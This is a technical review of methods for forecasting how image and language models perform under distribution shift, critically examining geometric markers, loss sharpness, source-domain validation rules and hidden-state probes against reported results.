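| Eight RegNets | 58 of 72 | 58 of 72 | 14 of 72 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Three vision transformers | 12 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 14 of 27 |
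| Wide ResNet | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| All 14 | 92 of 126 (73%) | 85 of 126 (67%) | 40 of 126 (32%) |

One comparison was a tie. The markers ranked the newer weights higher only for Wide ResNet, and their whole advantage over the simpler rule comes from that architecture. On the vision transformers, they did slightly worse than in-distribution accuracy.

The 126 comparisons are also far from independent. Each architecture contributes nine, and eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family. The newer weights often come from similar changes to the training recipe, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) note in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that label smoothing intensifies neural collapse. A single change could therefore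 have both compressed the clouds and harmed transfer in many of these networks.

The result is still useful for choosing a network. For one RegNet, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lowered probe accuracy on aircraft from 42.8% to 25.9%. The effective dimension had fallen from 11.1 to 8.6, so anyone who measured it would have had a warning that ID accuracy did not provide. The choice of marker seems less important. Other markers and pairs of markers, including neural collapse and the participation ratio, were right 62% to 76% of the time.

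### New tasks and corrupted images

These forecasts concern how useful a representation will be after someone trains a new probe on labelled examples of new classes. A hospital that installs a finished classifier, by contrast, relies on the classifier's own final layer and original list of diagnoses. Even for new tasks, the advantage may be temporary. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks to recognise flowers and cars, the older and newer weights ended up with similar accuracy, though the older ones sometimes learned faster at first.

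Their test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is closer to the hospital's situation, because the classes stay the same and it scores the network's own answers. ID test accuracy was the strongest predictor there, although it sometimes failed. The relation between compressed clouds and poor performance did not hold, and the geometric patterns varied with the type of corruption. A buyer worried about noisy or badly lit images would have predicted performance better from ID test accuracy than from the geometry.

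### Neighbour graphs

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report strong geometric correlations for shifts that leave the classes unchanged. They applied their method, TorRicc, mainly to checkpoints of an 18-layer ResNet, saved at intervals during its training on CIFAR-10.

For each checkpoint, they scale the representations of the source images to the same length and build a graph for each class. Two images are linked if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours, and closer pairs get heavier links. They then average two measures over the classes.

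Spectral complexity summarises the whole graph. If W holds the weights of the links and D holds the total weight at each point, it is the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues of

I − D^(−1/2) · W · D^(−1/2).

This sum grows with the number of ways to connect all the points without forming a loop, after a correction for the weight at each point. Hazratian and Zia interpret a high value as a sign of a tangled class.

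Curvature is local. For linked images u and v,

curvature = 1 − W₁(μ_u, μ_v) / d(u, v),

where μ_u spreads a total weight of 1 over the neighbours of u, W₁ is the Wasserstein distance and d is the distance along the graph. It is positive when the two neighbourhoods are closer together than the images themselves.

The measures can give conflicting predictions about robustness. For example, three images linked in a row have a spectral complexity of 0.69 and a curvature of 0. Linking the two end images to form a triangle raises the complexity to 0.81, which should mean lower robustness, but also raises the curvature to 0.5, which should mean higher robustness.

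Across checkpoints, lower complexity and higher curvature went with higher OOD accuracy, but so did much simpler measures:

| Measure on source images | Spearman's rho with OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anisotropy (how unevenly variation is spread across directions) | +0.93 |
| Feature norm (the length of the representation vectors) | −0.91 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.88 |
| Heat trace (another summary of the same eigenvalues) | +0.84 |
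| Persistence of separate clusters within a class | −0.70 |
| Curvature | +0.68 |
| CKA | +0.11 |

Hazratian and Zia conclude that the graphs capture structure that standard similarity and norm-based measures do not. Their table doesn't support this conclusion for the norm, which is easier to compute and correlated slightly more strongly than either of their two measures.

### Training time as a common cause

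The checkpoints all come from one training run, which could explain most of these correlations. A network usually becomes more accurate on both source and target data as it trains. Any property that changes steadily during training will therefore correlate with accuracy, whether or not it is related to robustness. If accuracy rose at every checkpoint, the number of training epochs (passes through the data) would correlate with accuracy at a rho of 1.

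In the selection test, spectral complexity picked the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy, 89.8%, but this was the last one, from epoch 199. Curvature picked epoch 60, with an accuracy of 71.3%, and a combination of the two picked epoch 160, with 86.3%. Most developers would keep the final checkpoint by default, which would have given the same accuracy as the best of these choices without measuring any geometry.

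A second selection test used corrupted images from another dataset, Tiny-ImageNet-C. Selecting by complexity now gave epoch 20, and selecting by the combined score gave epoch 60. According to the study, both tests used the same checkpoints and the same CIFAR-10 source images. But a measure computed only from source images gives the same selection when only the target changes, so something else must have differed between the tests. This makes the second test hard to interpret.

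Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, extend the method with measures of loops and gaps in the graphs and learn a weight for each measure. On 21 checkpoints of what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 run, the new score correlated with OOD accuracy at a rho of −0.945. The best checkpoint was again the one selected by complexity alone. Under the most severe image corruptions, another checkpoint was better, but by only 0.4 points.

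In the follow-up, Hazratian and colleagues also measured the effect of training time directly, using OGBN-Arxiv, a dataset of research papers where the test papers come from later years. They calculated partial correlations that control for training epoch, using 21 checkpoints from each of two seeds.

| Measure | Original rho | After controlling for epoch | After controlling for epoch and ID validation accuracy |
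|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters in the point cloud | +0.96 | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Loops in the point cloud | +0.94 | +0.21 | +0.37 |
| Loops and triangles in the graph | −0.55 | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| Heat trace | +0.05 | +0.21 | +0.32 |

The highest correlation fell from +0.96 to −0.21 after controlling for training time, so training time accounted for almost all of it. The remaining correlations are probably still too favourable, because each row shows only the measure in its family that did best under the strictest control. Hazratian and colleagues acknowledge that training progress inflates the raw correlations, but they do not correct for it in their main CIFAR-10 results.

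Another of their results has a simpler explanation than the one they offer. When they removed the part of the learning procedure that keeps the score stable under harmless changes, such as rotating the representations, the selected accuracy apparently fell from 92.5% to 70.5%. This test pooled every checkpoint with all five levels of image corruption, and the two figures match the accuracy of the checkpoint selected by complexity at the mildest and most severe levels. The score seems to have selected the same network both times, so the 22-point drop comes from more heavily corrupted images rather than a worse choice of checkpoint.

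#### Comparing different models

Comparing finished models avoids the time trend, but these tests are small. Across five versions of the image network ConvNeXt-T, spectral complexity had a rho of 0.90 with accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs. With five models, that means only two neighbouring models are in the wrong order. However, complexity had the same rho with ID accuracy, so the test does not show that complexity adds anything to ID accuracy as a predictor. The correlation is also positive, but on CIFAR-10 it was negative. If the sign is right, an assessor who had learned from CIFAR-10 to prefer low complexity would have preferred the worse ConvNeXt models.

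The two papers also give conflicting evidence about why the measures work. Hazratian and Zia shuffled the class labels before building the graphs and found that the correlations collapsed or reversed, which suggested that the structure of each class mattered. In the later paper, the correlations largely persisted after the same shuffling and disappeared only when the researchers scrambled the features or the links.

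### Whether compact classes help

Chou and colleagues find that networks whose classes vary in few directions transfer worse. In the TorRicc study, checkpoints with simpler and more tightly knit classes were more accurate under shift. Anisotropy, which is high when most of the variation lies in a few directions, had the largest positive correlation with accuracy under shift. The two studies concern different kinds of shift, so their findings need not contradict each other.

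Suppose a network learns to tell cars from birds and discards colour. Each class's representations then cluster more tightly, and a camera that distorts colours cannot change the network's answers. But a probe trained on those representations could not tell ripe tomatoes from green ones. Compact classes can therefore help when the discarded detail shifts but the labels stay the same, and hurt when a new task needs that detail.

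Harun and colleagues found a similar trade-off within a single network. They measured neural collapse at different layers of VGG17, trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and tested each layer on four datasets of new classes. Layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting that an image belonged to none of the known classes (a correlation of 0.77) but worse as a basis for a probe that had to learn the new classes (−0.60). Harun and colleagues therefore designed networks that discourage collapse in the early part and encourage it in the final part. They report good results using the early part for new tasks and the whole network for detection. Their correlations compare layers, so they do not show that the measure can rank different models.

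The harm from compression also depends on its direction. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that when networks learn without labels and are then applied to new tasks with only a few labelled examples, classes need to be compact only along the directions that separate them. For the tomatoes, variation in colour within the ripe class would make the task harder, but variation in shape would not. A single number for the size or dimension of a cloud cannot distinguish these cases. Compression also does not always harm transfer. Chou and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural collapse extended to new classes when the training data had enough classes and examples.

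The evidence that compact classes harm transfer is stronger than the evidence that they protect a deployed classifier. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, compression was consistently linked to poor transfer among finished networks with similar ID accuracy. The evidence for protection comes mainly from checkpoints of one run, so training time could explain the correlation.

### Paths through the network

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, look at the connections between neurons instead of the positions of points. They call a connection significant for an image if its contribution, which is its weight multiplied by the incoming activation, is large relative to the receiving neuron's total input. For each class, they record how often each connection is significant, then compare every pair of classes using the Kullback-Leibler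 divergence. A high average divergence means that different classes have different significant connections.

To test whether this separation could reveal memorisation, they trained InceptionV3, an image network, on ImageNet with randomly shuffled labels. A network can fit such labels only by memorising individual images.

| Network | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Normal labels | Normal labels, tested on ImageNet-R |
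|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.009 | Not tested | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.000 | Not tested | 0.121 | 0.034 |

Normal training increased the separation about 45-fold in InceptionV3, while memorisation left it almost unchanged. Ordinary distances between activations were instead largest for the network that had memorised its labels. Separation was much lower on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, though this could be partly because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes.

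This does not yet forecast OOD accuracy. An ordinary ID test would also expose a network that had memorised random labels, because the network would do no better than chance on new images. Measuring the drop on ImageNet-R requires labelled target images. The separation on source images is available in advance, but it was higher for InceptionV3 than for ResNet-50, and this order reversed on ImageNet-R. Khaitan and Banerjee do not relate either ranking to the networks' accuracy.

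Their second proposed sign of robustness, low entropy within each class, fared worse. Entropy here measures how unpredictably the network uses its connections across images of the same class. The text describes a marked decrease in entropy after normal training, but the reported average for InceptionV3 rose from 0.043 to 0.299.

### Telling causes of failure apart

A geometric marker can correlate with failure without identifying its cause. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a geometric explanation must specify a quantity, such as the dimension of a representation or the angle between two subspaces, because each leads to a different prediction that a test could refute. The quantity must also distinguish between explanations. They point out that rank collapse, in which a representation loses dimensions, and manifold shift, in which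 its point clouds move, can fit the same pattern of failures.

An assessor may be able to detect lost dimensions from source data before deployment, but not the movement of target inputs. A model whose source data forms high-dimensional clouds could still fail because a new scanner moves its images across the decision boundary.

Labelled target examples can help tell the causes apart. A new linear classifier trained on the target representations should restore accuracy if the clouds have moved but remain separable, but it will not if the representation has lost the information that distinguishes the classes. The transfer tests by Chou and colleagues always train a new classifier, so they can detect lost information but would miss most failures caused only by moved clouds. A deployed classifier keeps its old boundary, so it can fail for either reason.

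Shortcuts pose a similar problem for the markers. Chou and colleagues suggest that low dimension and utility indicate reliance on a few features, which would fit shortcut learning. But the number of features does not show which ones will keep working. In the earlier example with a shortcut and a core feature, each classifier uses one feature, so both have a participation ratio of 1, although one is 10% accurate on the target and the other 90%.

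## Tests of flatness and source consistency as selection rules

A developer with several candidate models needs a rule for choosing one. A stability measure can correlate with OOD accuracy across a large pool and still lead to a poor choice, because it may separate weak models from strong ones but rank the strongest few incorrectly. An alternative that takes little compute is to pick the model with the best accuracy on held-out source data. Researchers have proposed both the flatness of the training loss and consistency across source domains as better rules.

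### Adaptive sharpness

Plain sharpness is the largest rise in training loss from moving the weights by at most a distance ρ. Rescaling a network's layers can change its sharpness without changing any prediction, as with the curvature in the earlier sharpness-based bound. For example, the model w · a · x predicts 2x both when w = 2 and a = 1 and when w = 4 and a = 0.5, but adding 0.1 to a changes the prediction by 0.2x in the first case and 0.4x in the second. A ranking by plain sharpness may therefore reflect only the scale of the weights.

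Adaptive sharpness instead limits the change in each weight to a fraction of that weight's size:

maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ρ · |w_i|.

With ρ = 0.1, the product w · a can rise to 2.42 for both pairs of weights (2.2 × 1.1 and 4.4 × 0.55), so the pairs now have the same sharpness.

Doubling a classifier's final scores leaves its answers unchanged but raises its confidence, which changes both the loss and the sharpness. Dividing each input's scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss removes the effect of scale.

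Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness with and without this last correction in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest models do well even if some sharp ones do too. The weak hypothesis would be enough for a selection rule, but neither hypothesis held in any of their settings.

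| Models | What varied | Relation between sharpness and OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Weight decay, dropout, image augmentation and other settings | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training time and other settings | Negative: flatter models did worse |
| 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed | Correlation of at most 0.04 |

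The BERT result is especially clear because the copies' error rates varied so widely, from 45% to 95% on one OOD test.

Higher learning rates tended to produce flatter models, but whether flatter models were also more accurate depended on the setting. A high learning rate can help when a network learns from scratch, but when developers fine-tune CLIP, it moves the network further from pre-trained features that were already robust, so the flatter models lost more accuracy on drawings and sketches.

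The researchers also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks trained with the same augmentation, sharper ones had clearly higher test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with the score correction and −0.36 without it. The correlations across all the networks are the relevant ones for an assessor comparing products from different suppliers, since their training recipes differ.

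No single definition of sharpness is likely to solve this. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a simple linear model in which, under a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have an average-case sharpness of 1 and a worst-case sharpness of 1, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have 2 and 0.5. The first set is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. Which set is better depends on whether the true rule uses one feature or many.

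#### Sharpness against source validation

An earlier study, *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021), compared sharpness directly with its less compute-intensive competitor. It used DomainBed, a benchmark whose datasets each contain several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) after finding that inconsistent selection criteria made published methods hard to compare. Vedantam and colleagues trained about 12,000 networks on three of its datasets and tested each network on a domain left out of training.

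Error on held-out source data had a rank correlation of 0.712 with error on the new domain, while sharpness had a correlation of 0.117. A regression that used both reached 0.710, so sharpness added nothing.

The Jacobian norm, which measures how fast a network's outputs change with its inputs, looked more useful. It scored 0.420 alone and 0.762 together with source error, but its correlation was 0.83 on rotated digits and about zero on the other two datasets. Vedantam and colleagues also reported only the best-correlated version of each kind of measure, and some versions used images from the new domain.

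### Training methods that seek flat minima

Defenders of flatness can point to training methods that seek it and improve OOD accuracy. The best known is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. SWAD instead averages the weights from many points along a training run. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) notes that this reaches flat regions without measuring sharpness.

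Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DGSAM*, compared such methods on five DomainBed datasets, taking many of the baseline figures from earlier papers.

| Training method | Mean OOD accuracy, five datasets | Accuracy on wildlife cameras (TerraIncognita) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.8% | 47.0% |
| SAM | 64.5% | 43.3% |
| SWAD | 66.9% | 50.0% |
| DGSAM | 67.2% | 49.9% |
| DGSAM with SWAD | 67.8% | 51.1% |

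The better methods gain three to four points over ordinary training. Plain SAM gains less than one, and it loses almost four points on the wildlife photographs.

A second comparison is more favourable to SAM, but less so than its headline figures suggest. Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report that SAM beat the standard optimiser Adam by an average of 4.76% over four shifts, a relative gain equal to about 3.4 percentage points. Most of this gain comes from digits with raised pixel values, where accuracy was 85.0% with Adam and 93.9% with SAM. The other three gains were between 0.8 and 2.6 points. The reported gain of 8.01% for the strongest variants is based on the best of eight for each target, which can only be chosen using target labels. SAM also ran with a learning rate ten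 times that of the Adam baseline, which could account for part of the difference.

#### Why training for flatness can help when measuring it does not

A training method changes much more than the flatness of the final model, so SAM can improve a network even if the flattest network in a collection is not the best one.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, show how far apart the two can be. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 in six ways. Each way used the same ten seeds, so the runs began from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. They then measured sharpness with a score that does not change when layers are rescaled. (The score is called relative flatness, but higher values mean a sharper minimum.)

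| Training | Accuracy on corrupted images | Sharpness score |
|---|---|---|
| No added regularisation | 58.6% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 58.6% | 60 |
| SAM | 66.3% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 67.1% | 89 |
| Image augmentation | 68.8% | 2,903 |
| Image augmentation and SAM | 71.4% | 4,971 |

SAM raised accuracy by nearly eight points and made the network sharper by this score. Choosing the flattest of the six would have given accuracy 12.8 points lower than choosing the sharpest. SAM also made the ten copies agree more often, cutting the share of test images on which two copies disagreed from 28% to 17%. Seed agreement therefore rose while flatness fell, though both are forms of stability defined at the start.

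Confidence may explain some of this pattern. The networks without augmentation fitted their training images almost perfectly, and very confident predictions can make the loss look flat, as in the example with doubled scores. Preferring sharp models would not be safe either, because weight decay alone increased sharpness without improving accuracy. In a separate experiment, networks that had memorised random labels were much sharper than networks trained on correct labels.

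Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the loss robust in some important directions near the current weights, which need not lower sharpness by every measure. Theory also supports distinguishing sharpness-aware training from flatness itself. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, on some convex problems, a sharpness-aware method reaches a flat minimum that generalises worse than the solution ordinary gradient descent finds. SAM itself can end at a minimum that is not flat.

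The success of weight averaging does not depend on flatness alone. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that, on a dataset of household objects, SAM and an averaging method reached similar flatness, but averaging was more accurate on the held-out artistic images. Combining the two produced the flattest model, but it was less accurate than averaging alone. The 2024 survey by Yu and colleagues describes the same problem when SAM is added to SWAD.

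In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained networks on modular addition, a task on which a network may memorise its training examples long before it becomes accurate on new ones. SAM alone made the networks flatter, but they kept memorising. Weight decay triggered the change to a general solution, and adding SAM to weight decay reduced the training epochs needed to as little as a quarter. The test was in-distribution, but it shows that seeking flatness can speed up learning without identifying which solution is general.

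Harwani also builds two networks for a task whose correct answer is the product of the first two inputs, each −1 or +1. One network memorises the training set, with one neuron for each example, and outputs zero on anything else. The other has one neuron for each of the four combinations of the first two inputs and is always right. In both, each training example activates exactly one neuron, with the same strength, so the sum of the curvatures is the same. With enough training examples, the memorising network has larger weights overall, so weight decay penalises it more.

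#### Flat on average, sharp in each domain

When training data come from several domains, the average loss can be flat even where each domain's loss is changing. Suppose one weight x gives a loss of |x − 1| in one domain and |x + 1| in another. Between −1 and 1, the average loss is always 1, although each domain's loss changes as fast as x does. Song and colleagues call such regions fake flat minima and found that SAM can converge to them.

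DGSAM perturbs the weights for one domain after another instead of using the average loss. On a dataset with six visual styles, it reduced mean sharpness within individual domains from 4.79 to 2.98 and reached 45.5% accuracy, compared with 44.3% for SAM. The result suggests examining domains separately, which is also possible when choosing between models.

### Choosing by consistency across source domains

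Pooled validation chooses the model with the best accuracy on held-out examples from all the source domains mixed together. Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates deployment more closely. With three source domains, a developer trains on two, tests on the third, and repeats this until each domain has served as the test. The spread of the three scores then indicates how much performance depends on the domain. (The error stability in an earlier bound also compared source domains, but kept the trained model fixed.)

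In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested whether this leads to better choices. In a preliminary study, a score that averaged the mean and the minimum across held-out domains did no better than pooled validation. Target accuracy was 0.12 points lower on images (the interval included zero) and 0.34 points lower on product reviews (interval −0.65 to −0.05).

The main study used image datasets and a fixed pool of 64 configurations for each task. A configuration is a set of training settings, such as the learning rate and weight decay. Zaveri developed a new rule on two datasets, VLCS and Office-Home, after looking at how all 64 configurations performed on every target:

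1. Keep the 16 configurations with the best pooled validation accuracy.
2. For each of these, compute the leave-one-domain-out accuracies and subtract their standard deviation from their mean.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest result, averaged over three training seeds.

A configuration with accuracies of 80%, 80% and 80% scores 80. One with 90%, 85% and 74% has a higher mean, 83%, but subtracting its standard deviation of 6.7 gives a score of 76.3, so it ranks lower.

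The development data also show why a score's correlation with target accuracy is a poor guide to how well it selects configurations. Without the shortlist, the mean-minus-deviation score had a lower average rank correlation with target accuracy than the plain leave-one-domain-out mean (0.75 compared with 0.82), but its choices were closer to the best configuration in the pool, falling short by 1.2 points on average compared with 2.1. Pooled validation did best on both measures, with a correlation of 0.87 and a shortfall of 0.9 points.

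#### The frozen test

Zaveri then fixed the rule before training or testing anything on two new datasets. TerraIncognita contains photographs from wildlife cameras at four locations, and SVIRO contains synthetic images of the back seats of ten car models. Each location or car model served once as the unseen target, which gave 14 targets.

| Dataset | Mean change from pooled validation (percentage points) | Wins | Losses |
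|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | +0.097 (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960) | 5 | 9 |

As designed, the rule chose configurations with better consistency scores on the source data than those chosen by pooled validation in all 14 cases, but only five of its choices were more accurate on the target.

The small positive average depends on how the targets are weighted, and would be −0.05 points if all 14 counted equally. The average also depends on a few large effects, including a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location and a loss of 4.3 points on one car model.

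#### Why freezing the rule matters

The development datasets could not fairly test the rule, because Zaveri had used their target results to design it. A rule adjusted until it works on known targets may fit the peculiarities of those targets, even if applying it uses no target labels.

Once the outcomes were known, Zaveri noticed that the rule had five wins and three losses when its choice ranked second to eighth in pooled validation, but no wins and six losses when its choice ranked lower. This pattern suggested shortening the list from 16 configurations to eight, but the shorter version did worse in a later comparison on all four datasets, averaging −0.37 points against +0.09 for the original.

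That comparison covered nine alternatives to pooled validation, whose average effects ranged from −0.47 to +0.09 points. Zaveri also repeatedly chose a rule using three datasets and applied it to the fourth, which lowered accuracy by 0.43 points on average. Zaveri did not register the plan publicly, so "frozen" here refers to the documented order of the work.

#### What the interval leaves open

The interval runs from an average loss of about 0.7 points to an average gain of almost one. A gain of one point might be worth having, so the test does not establish that the two rules are equivalent. At least on these datasets, it is evidence against gains as large as the three points that SWAD achieved over ordinary training. The interval reflects variation among the 14 targets but not among datasets, of which there were only two.

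The setting also limited what any rule could achieve. On seven of the ten car models, pooled validation already gave an accuracy above 95%. On the wildlife cameras, accuracy was only 20% to 31% after a short run of 200 updates to only the last part of a pre-trained network. Longer training or a newer network might give a different result.

#### The effect of random seeds

Zaveri trained each chosen configuration with five seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was typically 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 points on SVIRO, far more than the average effect of the rule. If seeds affect two configurations independently, a 2.3-point difference between their five-seed means on TerraIncognita is only about 1.6 standard errors.

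In 11 of the 14 tasks, the frozen rule's choice beat the pooled choice with some seeds and lost with others, so a developer who trained each configuration once could have found either one better. On two car models, the rule's choice won with four of the five seeds but had a lower average, because it lost by more with the fifth seed than it gained with the other four combined.

Seed noise can also affect which configuration is chosen, since the one with the highest score among 16 may have come out on top by chance in its three source runs. The standard deviation in the score may add noise too, because it comes from only three source domains on TerraIncognita and nine on SVIRO. Zaveri could not separate the effect of this noise from two other possible causes. The differences between source domains may not resemble the shift to the target, and each leave-one-domain-out model learns from one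 domain fewer than the final model. The extra validation took 4,896 training runs, on top of the 2,688 that pooled validation needed, and Zaveri kept pooled validation.

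## Experiments on the internal states of language models

Assessors of a language model often want to forecast a behaviour instead of an accuracy figure. For example, they may want to know whether the model will state something false, misjudge a computer program or change character after further training. Researchers have looked for signs of all three in the model's hidden states, which are its representations of a text at each layer and each token (a word or piece of a word).

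### Fitting a direction

The simplest method takes two sets of texts, such as true and false statements, averages the hidden states in each set and subtracts:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).

A new text's score is how far its hidden state lies along the direction v. Two alternatives are a linear probe and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most.

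The choice between PCA and the mean difference matters when the paired texts differ in more than one way. Suppose each correct program differs from its incorrect partner by 1 on a correctness axis and, equally often, by +5 or −5 on a length axis. The mean difference is (1, 0), which points along correctness. PCA first subtracts this mean, which leaves (0, 5) and (0, −5), so its first component points along length. If correct programs were always longer, the mean difference would be (1, 5) and would also reflect mostly length. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe how PCA can lose a weak signal and the mean difference can dilute it.

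"Stable" can mean that refitting a probe gives nearly the same direction, that the refitted probe gives the same labels, or that a probe stays accurate on new inputs. None of these measures whether the model's behaviour is stable, because the probe is a separate classifier that plays no part in producing the model's answers.

A direction that separates true statements from false ones can fail badly on inputs that look similar to those it was fitted on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fits probes to simple factual statements and tests them on negated versions. Probes at layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on the original statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes at middle layers worked on both. An assessor could not have identified the reliable layers from the in-distribution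 scores. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a similar failure under negation in medical question answering, and another when the collection of texts changed. A change of register, such as the level of formality, did little harm.

### Changing what counts as true

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measured the stability of both probes and answers in 21 language models. Its method, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), adds new statements to those that count as true and checks whether the statements that are actually true still count as true.

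The added statements are neither true nor false in the real world. Some are fictional and mention places such as Bikini Bottom, which probably appear in a model's training data. Others are synthetic and use invented names, such as a city called Norminsk. The researchers made one synthetic set with letter patterns like those of real statements and another with patterns like those of the fictional ones. They also tested a smaller fictional set of only statements that are true within their own story.

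They applied each perturbation in two ways. To test representations, they retrained a linear probe with the added statements labelled true. To test behaviour, they put 100 of the added statements before a question asking whether a real statement was true, false or neither.

A retraction is a true statement that the probe or model classed as true before the change but not after it. This includes statements classed as "neither" after the change. The retraction rate is the number of retractions divided by the number of true statements originally classed as true. If a model classed 800 true statements as true before the change and only 600 of them as true after it, its retraction rate is 0.25.

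| Statements added as true | Median retraction rate in answers: city locations | Median retraction rate in answers: word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, patterned on real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, patterned on fiction | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| All fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Unfamiliar statements therefore disrupted the answers more than familiar ones. The probabilities the models gave to the words confirmed that the synthetic statements were the least familiar. The pattern was weaker in the third subject, drugs and the conditions they treat.

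The probes hardly changed, with median retraction rates below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicine and 0.08 for definitions. A forecast of the answers based on the probe's rate for cities would have been wrong by a factor of at least 25 for the synthetic statements.

Part of this gap comes from the design. Retraining the probe changes its labels but not the hidden states of the test statements, while adding 100 statements to the prompt does change those hidden states. The low rates show that a linear boundary can still classify real truths correctly when invented statements are grouped with them, but they don't show that the model's internal state is stable while it reads the invented statements. Running the original probe on the hidden states from the longer prompt would test that more directly.

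The retractions included a cluster of rare or obscure concepts in 15 of the 21 models, and a cluster of technical terms in 12. An assessor could use a list of such clusters to decide which facts to check first, even without a forecast of the overall rate.

### Predicting when a verdict is wrong

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge their own work with a yes or no. They used tests to check which judgements were right. They asked whether a model's hidden state as it made a judgement could predict whether that judgement was right, and whether the prediction would still hold when the programming language changed among Python, C++ and Java.

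An ordinary probe uses the whole hidden state, including parts that may only happen to correlate with correctness in one language. They therefore also searched for six directions that control the verdict. Suppose the model accepts program A and rejects program B. The method takes the part of A's hidden state that lies along the six directions and copies it into the run on B:

new state = h_B + RRᵀ(h_A − h_B),

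where the columns of R are the six directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Training adjusts R until the run on B ends with A's verdict as often as possible.

The six directions yield two predictors. The first uses a probe that reads only the six coordinates, and treats a verdict as more reliable the further the probe's probability is from one half. The second copies the coordinates into 16 other runs and measures how consistently those runs adopt the verdict.

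| Predictor of a correct verdict (AUROC) | Qwen3-Coder: same language | Qwen3-Coder: new language | gpt-oss: same language | gpt-oss: new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on the whole hidden state | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Probe on the six directions | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Copying into 16 other runs | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

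For Qwen3-Coder, the ordinary probe fell from 0.76 to 0.67 in a new language, while both causal methods fell only to 0.73. The six-direction probe beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). Random sets of six directions reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so the gain came from the choice of directions, not from using fewer of them.

Neither causal method had a significant advantage for gpt-oss. At some of its layers, copying the six coordinates produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, yet a probe on those coordinates did little better than chance in a new language. The directions therefore caused the verdict without indicating whether it was right, unlike in the parentheses experiments, where an attention pattern could predict a behaviour without causing it.

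Confidence was the most stable predictor in the table but the least informative. For gpt-oss, it was barely better than chance in either setting.

A probe can also become less reliable on data where the model's own judgement is better. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC of a probe trained on C++ fell from 0.87 on C++ to 0.64 on Python, while the accuracy of the model's own verdicts rose from 64% to 74% (averaged over correct and incorrect programs).

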